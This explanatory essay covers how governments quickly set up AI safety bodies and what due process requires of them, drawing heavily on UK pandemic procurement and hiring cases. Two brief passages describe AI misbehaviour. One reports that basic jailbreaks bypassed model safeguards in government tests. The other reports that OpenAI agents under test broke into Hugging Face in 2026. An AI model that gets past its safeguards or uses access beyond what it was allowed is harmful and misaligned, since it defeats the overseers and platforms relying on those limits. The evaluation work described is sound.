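# Speed and due process when governments build AI safety bodies quickly

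## Fast-built AI safety bodies and what due process asks of them

An AI safety body is a government unit that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises ministers. Britain built one of the first in 2023, in time for the first global summit on AI safety, which it was to host on 1 November. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* records that ministers put up the first money in April for a unit on foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind services such as ChatGPT. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives 14 June as the date the unit's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, took up the post, but also lists 12 June as the start of the role. Counting from 14 June, he had 140 days before the summit.

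Ministers announced the chair's appointment on 18 June. On 7 September, 55 days before the summit, they renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, and a minister soon told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected its job of evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. On 19 October, 13 days before the summit, Munby (2023), the department's top official, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the department was still putting safeguards in place for the chair's investments. Hogarth (2023) reported that by 30 October the taskforce had tripled its research capacity and signed up 11 partner organisations. At the summit, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing.

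### What such a body does, and why government struggles to build one

Most of the work is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In April 2024 the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), tested publicly available models in four areas: cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the models' built-in safeguards, and their ability to act on their own. Basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, bypassed the safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The institute had also tested one frontier model before its release. It released Inspect, free software that lets outsiders run similar tests, and provided the staff for an international scientific report on AI risk.

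An ordinary department has almost nobody who can do this. When Hogarth arrived, his department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). The people it needed were in demand at companies with far more money, which also owned the models and most of the computing power for studying them. Ordinary procedure adds delay, since an open competition for a senior post or a large contract can take months. Two in a row could have used up most of the 140 days.

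The difficulty is older than AI. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the factory laws of the early nineteenth century achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to cover thousands of mills. Narayan said the institute had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026.

Governments often call a unit of this sort a taskforce, but the word has no fixed meaning. In *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Keenan observes that a taskforce has no formal designation or automatic powers, and that there is no playbook for setting one up. Two taskforces can therefore differ greatly in their authority and in who oversees them.

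### The bodies that recur

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The taskforce began inside a department and under that department's rules. Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government" in a progress report, but the report also said that it followed the same rules as the rest of government, including Treasury spending controls.

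The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is also industry's main point of contact in the US government and works abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

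The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the EU's AI Act, which gives the office a legal footing that the British and American bodies lacked when they started. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine the companies that make them. Because the office is part of the Commission, it must follow the Commission's ordinary rules on hiring and buying.

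The newest body, the US Super Intelligence Force, coordinates policy and does not test models itself. President Trump named it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group answers to the president and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). That period began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter and commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), so the report is due by 12 February 2027. The first meeting discussed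 no new laws or rules, but one of the vice chairs will build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The latest pressure for speed comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident that August.

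### The parts of due process and who enforces them

In American law, "due process" is the constitutional guarantee that the government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The wider sense, which matters for a new public body, is the set of ordinary rules that make public decisions fair. These rules fall into six groups, and in Britain different people enforce them.

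- Competition should be open. A department advertises a contract or a post so that any qualified bidder or candidate can try for it. A supplier who loses unfairly can sue. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, examines what the public got for its money.
- Deciders should be impartial. People declare their private interests and step out of decisions that touch them, which is called recusal. Officials responsible for ethics settle the terms in advance. Courts can also overturn a decision for apparent bias, which exists when a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there was any.
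- Like cases should get like treatment. Judges enforce this through judicial review, the procedure by which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, and procurement law gives bidders a claim of their own.
- Officials should write down their reasons. Auditors and judges both work from that record, and a department without one has trouble defending even a sensible choice.
- The public should be able to see the outcome. Parliamentary committees ask for what a department has not published, and a court can declare late publication unlawful.
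- Somebody outside should be able to review the whole. The NAO, the courts and Parliament do this routinely. For the largest failures ministers can set up a public inquiry.

Each of these enforcers has limited powers. The NAO can examine how well a department carried out a policy, but it may not question the policy's merits or cancel a contract. A committee can call witnesses and embarrass a minister, but it cannot overturn the decision. A judge can quash a decision, but only if it was unlawful and somebody with a sufficient interest brings a case, normally within three months. An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can compel evidence but cannot determine civil or criminal liability.

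They also arrive at different times, and a body built in 140 days may finish its founding work before most of them have started. The last can come years later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined purchases that began in early 2020, heard 48 witnesses in March 2025 and reported in July 2026. Even then, it had to withhold a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, to protect a criminal investigation.

The remaining checks are officials who can object beforehand. One is the accounting officer, the senior civil servant who answers personally to Parliament for a department's spending. Another is whoever decides how to handle a new leader's private interests. Munby, the permanent secretary, did both jobs for the British taskforce in 2023, serving as accounting officer and going through Hogarth's holdings with him. This was ordinary in Whitehall, but it meant that two of the few checks that could work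 before the summit depended on one official's time and judgement. The Lords committee applied some outside pressure, and Munby's October letter offered its chair a meeting to go through the steps in more detail.

Other governments divide the work differently. In the United States, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office do much of the auditing, each agency has its own ethics officials, and federal courts can set aside unlawful agency action. The EU has a Court of Auditors, an Ombudsman and a Court of Justice.

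### Three harms, and how one can lead to another

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence a public decision, or could reasonably seem to. AI safety bodies face these conflicts early because the people who understand the technology have usually worked for AI companies, invested in them or taken their research money. Hogarth arrived with shares in several AI companies. A conflict is not wrongdoing in itself, but it becomes a fault when nobody has declared it or dealt with it.

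Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is slow and hard to see, and often nobody intends it. Advisers who share a background may agree on which risks deserve a test and which can wait. A testing team that needs a company's next model has a reason to judge the last one leniently. In 2023 the British taskforce had no legal power to demand a model. It relied on a commitment by AI companies to grant "early or priority access", which the UK government publicised in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. CAISI has to keep the goodwill of the companies it tests while acting as their contact point in government. These facts show that both bodies were exposed to capture, not that it happened.

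Legitimacy is public acceptance that a body has the right to decide and decides fairly. A body with few legal powers depends on it, because its findings have influence only if people believe them. In its first progress report, the taskforce said it was needed because, without tests by a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

One harm can lead to another. For example, an undeclared shareholding might influence which company's offer of help a unit accepts. The unit might then grow dependent on that company and become cautious in its reports on subjects sensitive to the company. Once outsiders notice, they discount the accurate reports along with the overly cautious ones. The discredited body may then find it harder to hire independent experts and rely even more on industry.

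Suspicion can also undermine trust directly. In 2020 the British government set up a High Priority Lane, also known as the VIP Lane, for offers of personal protective equipment (PPE) from suppliers with the right contacts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) identified no cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final contracting decisions, but concluded that the lane had embedded unfairness and undermined public trust. Transparency International UK (2026), an anti-corruption group that had given evidence, highlighted the Inquiry's phrase "inherently biased towards those with connections to the UK government". An AI body whose staff are all honest could lose public trust in the same way if it has a route into its work that only well-connected people can find.

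### Why the evidence comes from the pandemic, and where it fits badly

In June 2023 British ministers said they were modelling the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Covid-19 vaccines with fast approvals and its own budget. In July 2026 a different UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* cited the same precedent for a second AI taskforce, this one for growth and public services. The 2023 taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had also worked on the pandemic response, running the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year.

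The pandemic also left a far better record than AI policy has, because auditors, judges and an inquiry with legal powers have all examined the same few months of hurried decisions. AI safety bodies are young and have had little scrutiny of that depth. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) lists some weaknesses that look familiar, such as too few officials with the right expertise and poor planning for the use of outside advisers. The Inquiry also blamed the High Priority Lane on a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions, and judged that better preparation would have made buying both fairer and quicker. If that is right, some of the apparent trade-off between speed and fairness comes from starting with nothing in place.

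The comparison with PPE is limited. Governments everywhere were bidding for bulk supplies of the same masks and gowns, and prices soared. Britain spent about £14.9 billion on PPE, roughly 150 times the AI taskforce's first £100 million, and almost £10 billion of that was wasted. An AI safety body mainly needs scarce people and access to models, and much of that access is free, so losses like those on PPE are unlikely. However, an auditor could easily miss a poor evaluation, because it leaves no unused stock to find.

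The urgency also differs. In spring 2020, delay left health workers without protection. Politicians chose the later deadlines, a summit date in 2023 and a 120-day window in 2026, so "there was no time" is a weaker excuse for skipping a safeguard. Kate Bingham (2021), who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, asked in *2021 Kate Bingham Romanes Lecture* whether lessons from "wartime" could serve a "peacetime" government.

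Success was also easier to recognise for vaccines. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence credit the Vaccine Taskforce's results partly to countable aims, such as doses bought and delivered. They want the new AI unit to have the same freedom to take risks, but concede that AI "will not announce itself the same way as the pandemic". AI safety has no similar count, so it is harder to show afterwards that a shortcut worked. The emergency also ended. The Vaccine Taskforce ran from April 2020 to September 2022, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, while AISI is in its fourth year.

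The most awkward difference is that an AI company may provide a safety body with models, computing power and former employees while also making the products the body has to judge, whereas a company that sold gowns to the health service in 2020 was only a seller.

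## Setting the mandate, reporting line and spending approvals

Before a new AI body hires anyone or buys anything, the government has to decide what the body is for, who it reports to and who approves its spending. A government in a hurry can make these decisions in a few weeks, but mistakes are awkward to correct later because staff, contracts and companies soon depend on the arrangement.

### The legal form

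The quickest course is to open a unit inside an existing department. The department already has legal powers, a budget, a payroll and an accounting officer, so nobody has to wait for Parliament. The Vaccine Taskforce began this way. According to *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2024), Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, sent a WhatsApp message to the Prime Minister's chief adviser on 24 March 2020 asking for support. Jones, a director in the business department, took up the work the next day, and the business secretary announced the taskforce on 17 April, 24 days after Vallance's message.

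A unit of this kind is not independent. Jones wrote that the taskforce reported to ministers from the outset, and an announcement was enough to end it in June 2022. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had little part in setting up the taskforce, which Jones attributed to haste and a very small team.

An American president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that can take effect the day it is signed. An order can make several agencies work together, which a single department cannot do, but it cannot appropriate money or give an agency powers that Congress has not granted. The next president can also revoke it without Congress, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The US AI Safety Institute survived because it belonged to the Commerce Department, but in June 2025 the department renamed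 it and changed its mandate without a vote in Congress.

Creating a body by statute usually takes longest, but a law can let the body demand information from companies, protect its head from dismissal and require the government to win a vote before closing it. The legislature can still cut the body's budget without changing the law. Several bills before Congress would give an American AI regulator powers of this sort.

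A government can also start with an interim body and give it a statutory basis later. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, began as an interim body in May 2010, and Parliament established it in statute the following year. An AI body could likewise start testing while lawyers draft the bill. The risk is that ministers get used to the interim body and never introduce the bill.

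### Who can refuse the money

In Britain the accounting officer has to judge spending against four tests. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, lists them in *Module 5 Report* (2026) as regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Regularity means that the spending has legal authority and keeps to the limits set by Parliament and the Treasury. Propriety concerns standards of public conduct. Value for money is a judgment of quality and effectiveness against cost, and feasibility is whether the plan can work in the time proposed.

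If a proposal fails a test and the minister still wants it, the accounting officer asks for a ministerial direction, a written order to go ahead. By giving it, the minister takes responsibility for the decision. The accounting officer sends the papers to the NAO, and the department normally publishes the letters. In July 2020, for example, the head of the tax authority asked for a direction before running Eat Out to Help Out, a subsidy for restaurant meals, because its value for money was too uncertain. The Chancellor gave the direction, and the scheme opened the next month.

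A ministerial direction takes little time because it needs only two letters, the official's objection and the minister's instruction to proceed. It lets the minister overrule a safeguard openly, and auditors can later see who objected and why. For a body working towards a summit date, this is much better than an official quietly dropping the objection.

Delegated spending limits also slow decisions. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes the usual limits in the business department. A director general, one of its most senior officials, could approve an investment of up to £20 million. Proposals between £20 million and £70 million went to the department's Projects and Investments Committee and then to ministers. Those above £70 million also needed Treasury approval, and any commercial deal above £10 million needed approval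 from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that oversees purchasing.

Anything "novel or contentious" needed Treasury approval, whatever its value. That rule could easily apply to an AI safety body, which may want to fund research or buy services that no department has paid for before. Raising the body's delegated spending limit would not exempt those proposals.

### The Vaccine Taskforce's faster route

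Kate Bingham set conditions before agreeing to chair the Vaccine Taskforce, including a clear mandate and a direct line to the Prime Minister. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the business and health departments were in tension, and that ministers and officials would interfere unless she had the Prime Minister's authority.

Bingham, the taskforce's chair, answered to the Prime Minister on strategy and to neither department. In a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she said that a ministerial committee took the large spending decisions and officials the smaller ones, while the business secretary answered to Parliament for the taskforce and its funds. A senior responsible owner, the official in charge of delivering the programme, reported to the department's accounting officer. Bingham could therefore press for a deal, and appeal to the Prime Minister if a department obstructed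 it, but could not authorise the payment. Jones records that the chair and the departments agreed their responsibilities on 13 May 2020, three days before the appointment became final.

The National Audit Office set out what changed in the approvals and what stayed the same:

| | Ordinary process | Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an investment decision | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |
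| Limit for a director general | £20 million | £50 million |
| Department's limit per investment | £70 million | £150 million |
| Commercial deals needing the Cabinet Office | Above £10 million | Above £50 million |
| Route above the department's limit | Committee, Treasury, then ministers | Committee, then one panel of four ministers |
| Full business case and accounting officer assessment | Required | Required |
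| Novel or contentious spending | Treasury approval at any value | Treasury approval at any value |

Much of the gain in speed came from putting the people who had to agree on the same panel. The ministerial panel brought together the business secretary, the health secretary, the Treasury minister in charge of public spending and a Cabinet Office minister. A new panel of senior officials handled investments between £50 million and £150 million, and its Treasury and Cabinet Office members could approve spending on behalf of their departments. The Treasury still had a say, but proposals no longer had to wait in its queue.

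A decision made in seven to nine days instead of the ordinary four weeks saves 19 to 21 days. Over ten successive decisions, the saving is 190 to 210 days, or more than six months. If the NAO's seven to nine days are working days, the ordinary route takes 20 working days, and the saving over ten decisions falls to between 22 and 26 weeks.

Britain's AI taskforce had 140 days before its summit, enough for five successive decisions at four weeks each, or 15 to 20 at the faster pace. This assumes that each decision has to wait for the one before. The ordinary committee could review ten independent proposals together and return them all after four weeks, so an official who identifies early which decisions depend on each other may save as much time as a new panel would.

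The higher spending limits get more credit for speed than they deserve. The Treasury raised the department's limit to £150 million only in September 2020, a month after the government signed its first vaccine contract. By 8 December the officials' panel had met three times and considered £165 million of proposals. The ministerial panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract, at an expected total cost of £2.9 billion. Most of the money therefore went through the ministerial route, where a full committee and four ministers still reviewed each deal.

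That was quick because the department's committee and the Treasury had already approved a business case for the whole programme in June and July, with initial funding of £5.23 billion. According to Jones, this document also set out how to adapt the approval process, and the permanent secretary and ministers agreed any new structures. By the time an individual contract arrived, the government had already settled whether to buy several unproven vaccines at once.

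The taskforce still took large risks with public money. By December 2020 the government had paid £914 million up front on five contracts, before the regulator approved any of the vaccines. Only one contract promised a full refund if the vaccine failed, and four put no cap on what the government might owe if people harmed by a vaccine sued the maker. Ministers also put £93 million into a vaccine manufacturing centre, partly to open it a year early, and then learned that it would be fully operational only two or three months early.

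The governance also had gaps. The reports comparing vaccine candidates used no common scoring system, which made it harder to see afterwards why one had been preferred to another. Officials did not settle the detailed duties of the senior responsible owner until November, five months after the appointment. Public Health England, which had long experience of vaccination programmes, complained that the taskforce's senior boards lacked people who knew how to get vaccines to patients. Regular senior representation began only in September.

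In the *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett, the inquiry's chair, praised the taskforce's "excellent work" and said that pandemic plans should provide for rapid specialist taskforces. Her praise concerned results, which she also credited to decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical trial network and the medicines regulator. The NAO did not examine value for money. The evidence therefore shows that a department can shorten approvals a great deal without dropping the business case or the accounting officer's assessment, but it cannot show how many of the vaccines would have arrived later under the old timetable.

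### Testing, protective equipment and ventilators

The national testing programme spent more than £25 billion, and its approvals were both slow and rushed. At first it had no budget or spending authority of its own. Ministers announced testing targets, and officials then had to buy enough capacity to meet them. Health department officials had to sign the contracts, but they had not negotiated them and had to be briefed first.

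On 22 July 2020 the Covid-19 testing programme asked the Cabinet Office to approve about £1.12 billion for six months of extra laboratory capacity. Lord Agnew, the minister who received the request, complained of having "less than one day" to consider it, although the government had known for three and a half months that testing was vital. The programme was still waiting for approval of a business case for 500,000 tests a day when the health department raised the target to 800,000, so officials had to redraft it. Simon Ridley, who led the government's Covid-19 taskforce, noted that officials were taking decisions one after another when they could have taken them in parallel.

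From August the programme could spend up to £25 million at a time without asking the Treasury. Spending its total of £25 billion in lots of that size would take a thousand separate decisions. The Vaccine Taskforce's limit was £150 million, so its first £5.23 billion would have taken 35. Baroness Harding, who ran the testing programme, told the inquiry that the limits caused capacity problems that autumn. A limit set too low does not guarantee careful scrutiny, because it can leave reviewers with too many requests that all arrive late.

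The Treasury set checks on PPE spending, but officials sometimes had little time to carry them out. It required the health department to try to keep prices within 25% of the current average, to have an accounting officer scrutinise each payment and to report its purchases weekly. Two finance officials did the accounting officer's job for offers under £100 million, and a more senior official handled those above. An offer could come with a dozen technical and financial documents, and each needed checking against five sets of data. Hallett found that the officials handled four offers a day on average and sometimes 11, which would leave less than an hour for each in a ten-hour day.

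The price test also failed, because officials had too much information to process and could not reliably match the price data to the kinds of equipment on offer. Stephen Barclay, the Treasury minister responsible for public spending, told the inquiry he had approved large sums while "deeply uncomfortable". In one case in March 2020, the department asked for $20 million for a batch of PPE, apparently after little checking of its safety. The Treasury agreed after the department said only two weeks of stock remained.

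Some spending never received approval. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said the scale of the emergency justified going outside some of the formal limits. In December 2020 and January 2021 his department asked for retrospective approval, and the Treasury refused requests that included £13 billion for PPE and £400 million for ventilators. The department then had to record the spending as irregular in its accounts.

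Nearly two-thirds of the money spent on PPE was wasted, and haste was only part of the reason. The department did not know how much stock hospitals already had, so it bought as if they had none. Its forecasters also tended to overestimate need because nobody wanted to run out, and Hallett agreed that too much was better than too little. But better records would have let officials buy less without risking a shortage. Approving the same bad forecast more slowly would have wasted nearly as much money.

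Fraud was a serious loss, but a smaller one than unused PPE. Between March and June 2020 the department spent £8.6 billion with new suppliers. Checks on a supplier generally had to finish within 24 to 48 hours, and from April within four hours for a promising offer. The department's anti-fraud unit had ten officials, six of them accredited investigators, and no formal role in buying. The department estimated its fraud losses at £256 million and had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. The UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of unused PPE, about 39 times the estimated fraud. Fraud losses may be higher than estimated, because the department has decided not to pursue £762 million of claims against suppliers, some of which may involve fraud.

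The Ventilator Challenge, in which British manufacturers quickly designed and built ventilators, had the lightest controls of the three. The Treasury let the Cabinet Office spend more than £400 million on condition that it ran as robust a buying process as time allowed. Professor Albert Sanchez-Graells, the inquiry's expert on emergency procurement, called the spending controls "extremely limited" and doubted that the Cabinet Office had met the condition. But the Cabinet Office's commercial specialists worked inside the design teams, and Ministry of Defence analysts checked the costs that firms claimed back. The government wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it did not use.

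Hallett nevertheless concluded that the processes had suited the programme, because everyone involved had accepted that some designs would fail. The inquiry still wanted the Treasury to keep proper, if light, oversight of spending on that scale.

### What separates the cases

The ventilator programme had less formal control than the PPE programme but was judged more favourably, so the amount of scrutiny does not distinguish the successes from the failures. One difference is whether anybody decided in advance how much failure to tolerate. The vaccine and ventilator teams backed several candidates, told the Treasury that some would fail and got agreement on that basis. The testing programme's targets were repeatedly changed by others. In December 2020 the Cabinet Office was encouraging it to shrink while 10 Downing Street wanted it to expand.

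The number of decisions also matters. Four ministers met six times to consider five vaccine contracts and several other deals, so they had time to read the papers. PPE buying involved hundreds of contracts and three accounting officers. Any approval process that relies on personal judgement will fail if it has to handle enough decisions, and the health department had no plan for adding qualified staff when the number of offers grew.

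The markets differed too, which weakens the comparison. Vaccine buyers dealt with a few large or well-known developers, and a regulator would test the product before anyone used it. PPE buyers dealt with thousands of suppliers they didn't know, and a day's delay might lose the shipment. The ventilator teams were paying British manufacturers for work. Panels like the Vaccine Taskforce's might have done little to help the people buying gowns in April 2020.

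Luck played some part as well. In June 2020 the business department estimated a 26% to 77% chance of developing and deploying a successful vaccine on schedule. If every candidate had failed, auditors would now be examining the upfront payments as waste, even though the decisions would have been just as sensible when ministers made them. This is a good reason to judge an approval process partly by its records, which don't depend on whether the gamble pays off.

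The testing case is the clearest warning because the lack of time was largely avoidable. The Hallett report recommends that each health department agree an emergency approval process with its treasury before the next pandemic. This is easier for an AI body, because governments choose summit dates months ahead, so officials can agree the limits, the panel and the list of expected purchases before the chair arrives.

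### How AI bodies have set their lines

British ministers promised their 2023 AI taskforce "agility and delegated authority", and Hogarth, its chair, had a line to the Prime Minister. The design plainly followed that of Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce. Munby, the AI taskforce's accounting officer, also appears on a Vaccine Taskforce chart from February 2021 as the business department's permanent secretary.

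The sums in AI were much smaller than those for vaccines. Under the business department's 2020 rules, the AI taskforce's entire first £100 million would have exceeded the ordinary £70 million limit on delegated spending but come within the Vaccine Taskforce's £150 million limit. Most of the AI taskforce's individual purchases would have been smaller than that total. The £10 million limit on commercial deals was more likely to cause delay, because a single large contract for computing power could exceed it. The novelty rule could also have applied. The taskforce remained under Treasury spending controls, so the Prime Minister's backing could get a proposal considered sooner but could not replace the accounting officer's assessment.

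The American centre now called CAISSI has a budget of about $10 million a year, less than the £13 million that the Vaccine Taskforce set aside annually for legal and professional services alone. A body that small seldom makes a purchase big enough to need a special panel. Its difficulty is instead that it lacks influence with companies and larger agencies, so it has to rely on someone else's authority.

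CAISI's formal authority comes from the Commerce Department, through NIST, but according to a November 2026 report, its staff answer informally to the White House. There is a reasonable case for this, because risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons concern several departments at once, and the White House can quickly settle questions that Commerce might spend weeks negotiating. Bingham wanted the Prime Minister's authority for much the same reason. A small technical team may also have more influence if it presents its findings directly to the people who decide AI policy.

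The objections concern accountability and scientific independence. If the White House sets the priorities while NIST approves the spending, Congress and the auditors may question officials who did not make the decision. Staff may also find it harder to report a result that embarrasses the administration or a company it favours. Even if nobody interferes, outsiders cannot confirm this, and CAISI's halt in publishing makes that problem worse.

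Bingham's direct reporting line was safer because it was formal and a different official was accountable for the spending. CAISSI could have the same protection with almost no delay if the White House and the Commerce Department published a short note stating who may request a test, who sees the results first and whether anyone outside NIST can change or delay them.

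## Recruiting leaders and technical staff quickly

Once ministers have settled a new body's mandate and money, they need to recruit a leader and technical staff. An ordinary search can take a long time. According to the High Court (2022), the British government's search for a permanent head of its new health protection body ran from 5 September 2020 to 24 March 2021. That is 200 days, compared with the 140 days the AI taskforce had before its summit.

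### The normal rule and the lawful exceptions

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to recruit on merit after fair and open competition. The Home Office promises candidates this in *Before you apply*, and it picks the best applicant against published criteria. The rule protects applicants who don't know the recruiter and gives the person hired an answer to any charge of favouritism.

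Section 12 of the same Act allows exceptions. The Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of these appointments, can approve one if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the job belongs to a government employment scheme. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), departments use exceptions to meet urgent needs and to bring in rare skills for a fixed period. However, people hired this way may not be eligible for internal jobs. The Ministry of Justice, for example, barred people hired under four of the exceptions, along with contractors and outside secondees, from applying for one of its internal posts. A specialist who wants a civil service career may therefore still have to win an open competition.

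Chairs and expert advisers are often not civil servants, and a minister can appoint them directly. Kate Bingham became chair of the Vaccine Taskforce this way, in what she called a temporary unpaid advisory position. Cabinet Office guidance on direct appointments tells officials to consider, among other things, how they will comply with discrimination law. A department can also borrow people from other employers on secondment. The AI taskforce borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design tests of AI's social effects.

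In the United States, most federal agencies must similarly advertise civil service jobs and rank the applicants, but there are exceptions. If the federal personnel office finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, an agency can use direct-hire authority, which drops the ranking and the usual preference for military veterans but keeps the public notice. The personnel office approved this route for several kinds of AI job in December 2023. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and they can request permission to pay more than the normal rate for a few critical posts.

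The European Commission chooses its permanent officials through EU-wide competitions, which the European Court of Auditors criticised in 2020 as poorly suited to hiring small numbers of specialists. Contract agents go through a shorter selection, and most of those in the Commission's own departments can stay no longer than six years. The Commission also borrows experts from national governments, which continue to pay their salaries.

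### What the High Court decided about unadvertised posts

In February 2022 the High Court ruled on three pandemic appointments that the government had made without advertising. Baroness Harding, a former telecoms chief executive, became head of NHS Test and Trace in May 2020 and interim chair of the new National Institute for Health Protection that August. Mike Coupe, who had just left his job as chief executive of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, became Test and Trace's director of testing in September. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, and the Runnymede Trust, a racial equality charity, brought the case. They had also challenged Bingham's appointment but dropped that part in October 2021, so the court never decided whether it was lawful.

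The Good Law Project lost on every ground, and the judges held that it did not have a sufficient interest to bring any of the claims. The Runnymede Trust won on one point, the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity whenever they use their powers, including when they hire. The government gave evidence that it had engaged its recruitment consultants, Russell Reynolds, through an official purchasing scheme with diversity requirements. The judges found this "nowhere near far enough", because no witness could explain what anybody had done about equality when deciding how to fill each post. An official had testified that an open competition was not feasible in May 2020. The judges said this missed the point, because the duty requires officials to consider equality but does not dictate how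 they recruit.

The judges declared that the health secretary had not complied with the duty when making the August and September appointments. They did not overturn either appointment, and both had already ended. The complaint about Harding's first post failed because the challengers missed the three-month limit.

The other claims failed. The challengers argued that the government had a practice of filling important posts with unpaid, well-connected people, which put ethnic minority and disabled candidates at a disadvantage. The judges found no such practice. They thought urgency explained each appointment better, and accepted that Harding and Coupe had declined payment. The challengers' statistics, such as a national survey of how many white Britons had friends from ethnic minorities, were also too general.

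The claim of apparent bias concerned Coupe, who was not on the consultants' list of 13 names. Harding, who had worked at Sainsbury's while he was there, suggested him, conducted the final interviews and was one of the three people who made the decision. The judges found nothing improper in this, because the connection was ten years old and Coupe was plainly qualified. They also held that the rules on apparent bias do not apply to recruitment, since choosing an employee is not like judging a case. They had already decided that neither group was entitled to bring this claim, so their view of the law was not essential to the result, and a later court might see it differently.

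The ruling offers an AI body some reassurance, because an appointment is not unlawful merely for being unadvertised. However, the judges accepted urgency in the middle of an epidemic, and nobody has asked a court whether a summit date would also justify skipping an advertisement. The government lost on one point, and the department can easily avoid the same defeat. Before anyone chooses the recruitment method, an official should write down how it might affect different groups and what the department will do about that, perhaps by telling its recruiters to look beyond the usual names. The judges warned against box-ticking, so the note has to reflect real thought, but it need not delay the search by more than a day.

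The ruling also leaves a gap. If a minister appointed an old colleague to run an AI body, the law on apparent bias would probably not help anyone who objected. Castle (2022), a barrister writing in *Good Law Project Ltd and another v Prime Minister and another*, noted that the court's approach may limit the claims that campaign groups can bring. The judges expected disappointed candidates to go to an employment tribunal instead, but someone who never saw an advert may not know that the job existed. For civil service posts, people can also complain to the Civil Service Commission, which updated its complaints guidance in November 2026. For direct ministerial appointments, most of the protection has to come from how officials run the selection.

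### How quickly governments have hired

The pandemic appointments show how fast a government can fill a senior post when it wants to.

| Post | How the government chose | Counted from | Days to appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of NHS Test and Trace | Consultants' list, officials' shortlist, Prime Minister's decision | 4 May 2020, when the Prime Minister agreed to create the post | 2 |
| Director of testing | Consultants' list plus Harding's suggestion, three rounds of interviews | 15 September 2020, when the search began | 8 |
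| Chair of the Vaccine Taskforce | Names reviewed inside Whitehall | 5 May 2020, when the health secretary approached Bingham | 10 |
| Permanent head of the health protection body | Full recruitment | 5 September 2020, when the search began | 200 |

By the morning after the decision to create the Test and Trace post, officials had a job description and a firm of consultants. By midday the consultants had sent a main list of 21 names, on which they described Harding as "unlikely to be available". She accepted within two days. The vaccine appointment took longer, at ten days, partly because officials checked Bingham's private interests.

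Bingham (2024), in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, was open about how much recruitment depended on personal contacts. She had known the Prime Minister at university, though not closely, and had worked with the chief scientific adviser for years. Clive Dix, whom she had backed as chief executive of two of her companies, volunteered to be her deputy. He then recruited the experts who assessed the vaccines, looking for people with current industry knowledge and good industry connections. This was probably the quickest way to find people who understood vaccine manufacturing, but it would have missed equally good people whom Bingham and Dix didn't know.

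The taskforce had a useful safeguard in its director general, Nick Elliott. The cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, chose him when Bingham was appointed. Bingham hired the industry experts, while Elliott recruited the Whitehall team and made sure that everything was legally and procedurally correct. An AI body with a chair from the technology industry could divide the work this way without losing any time.

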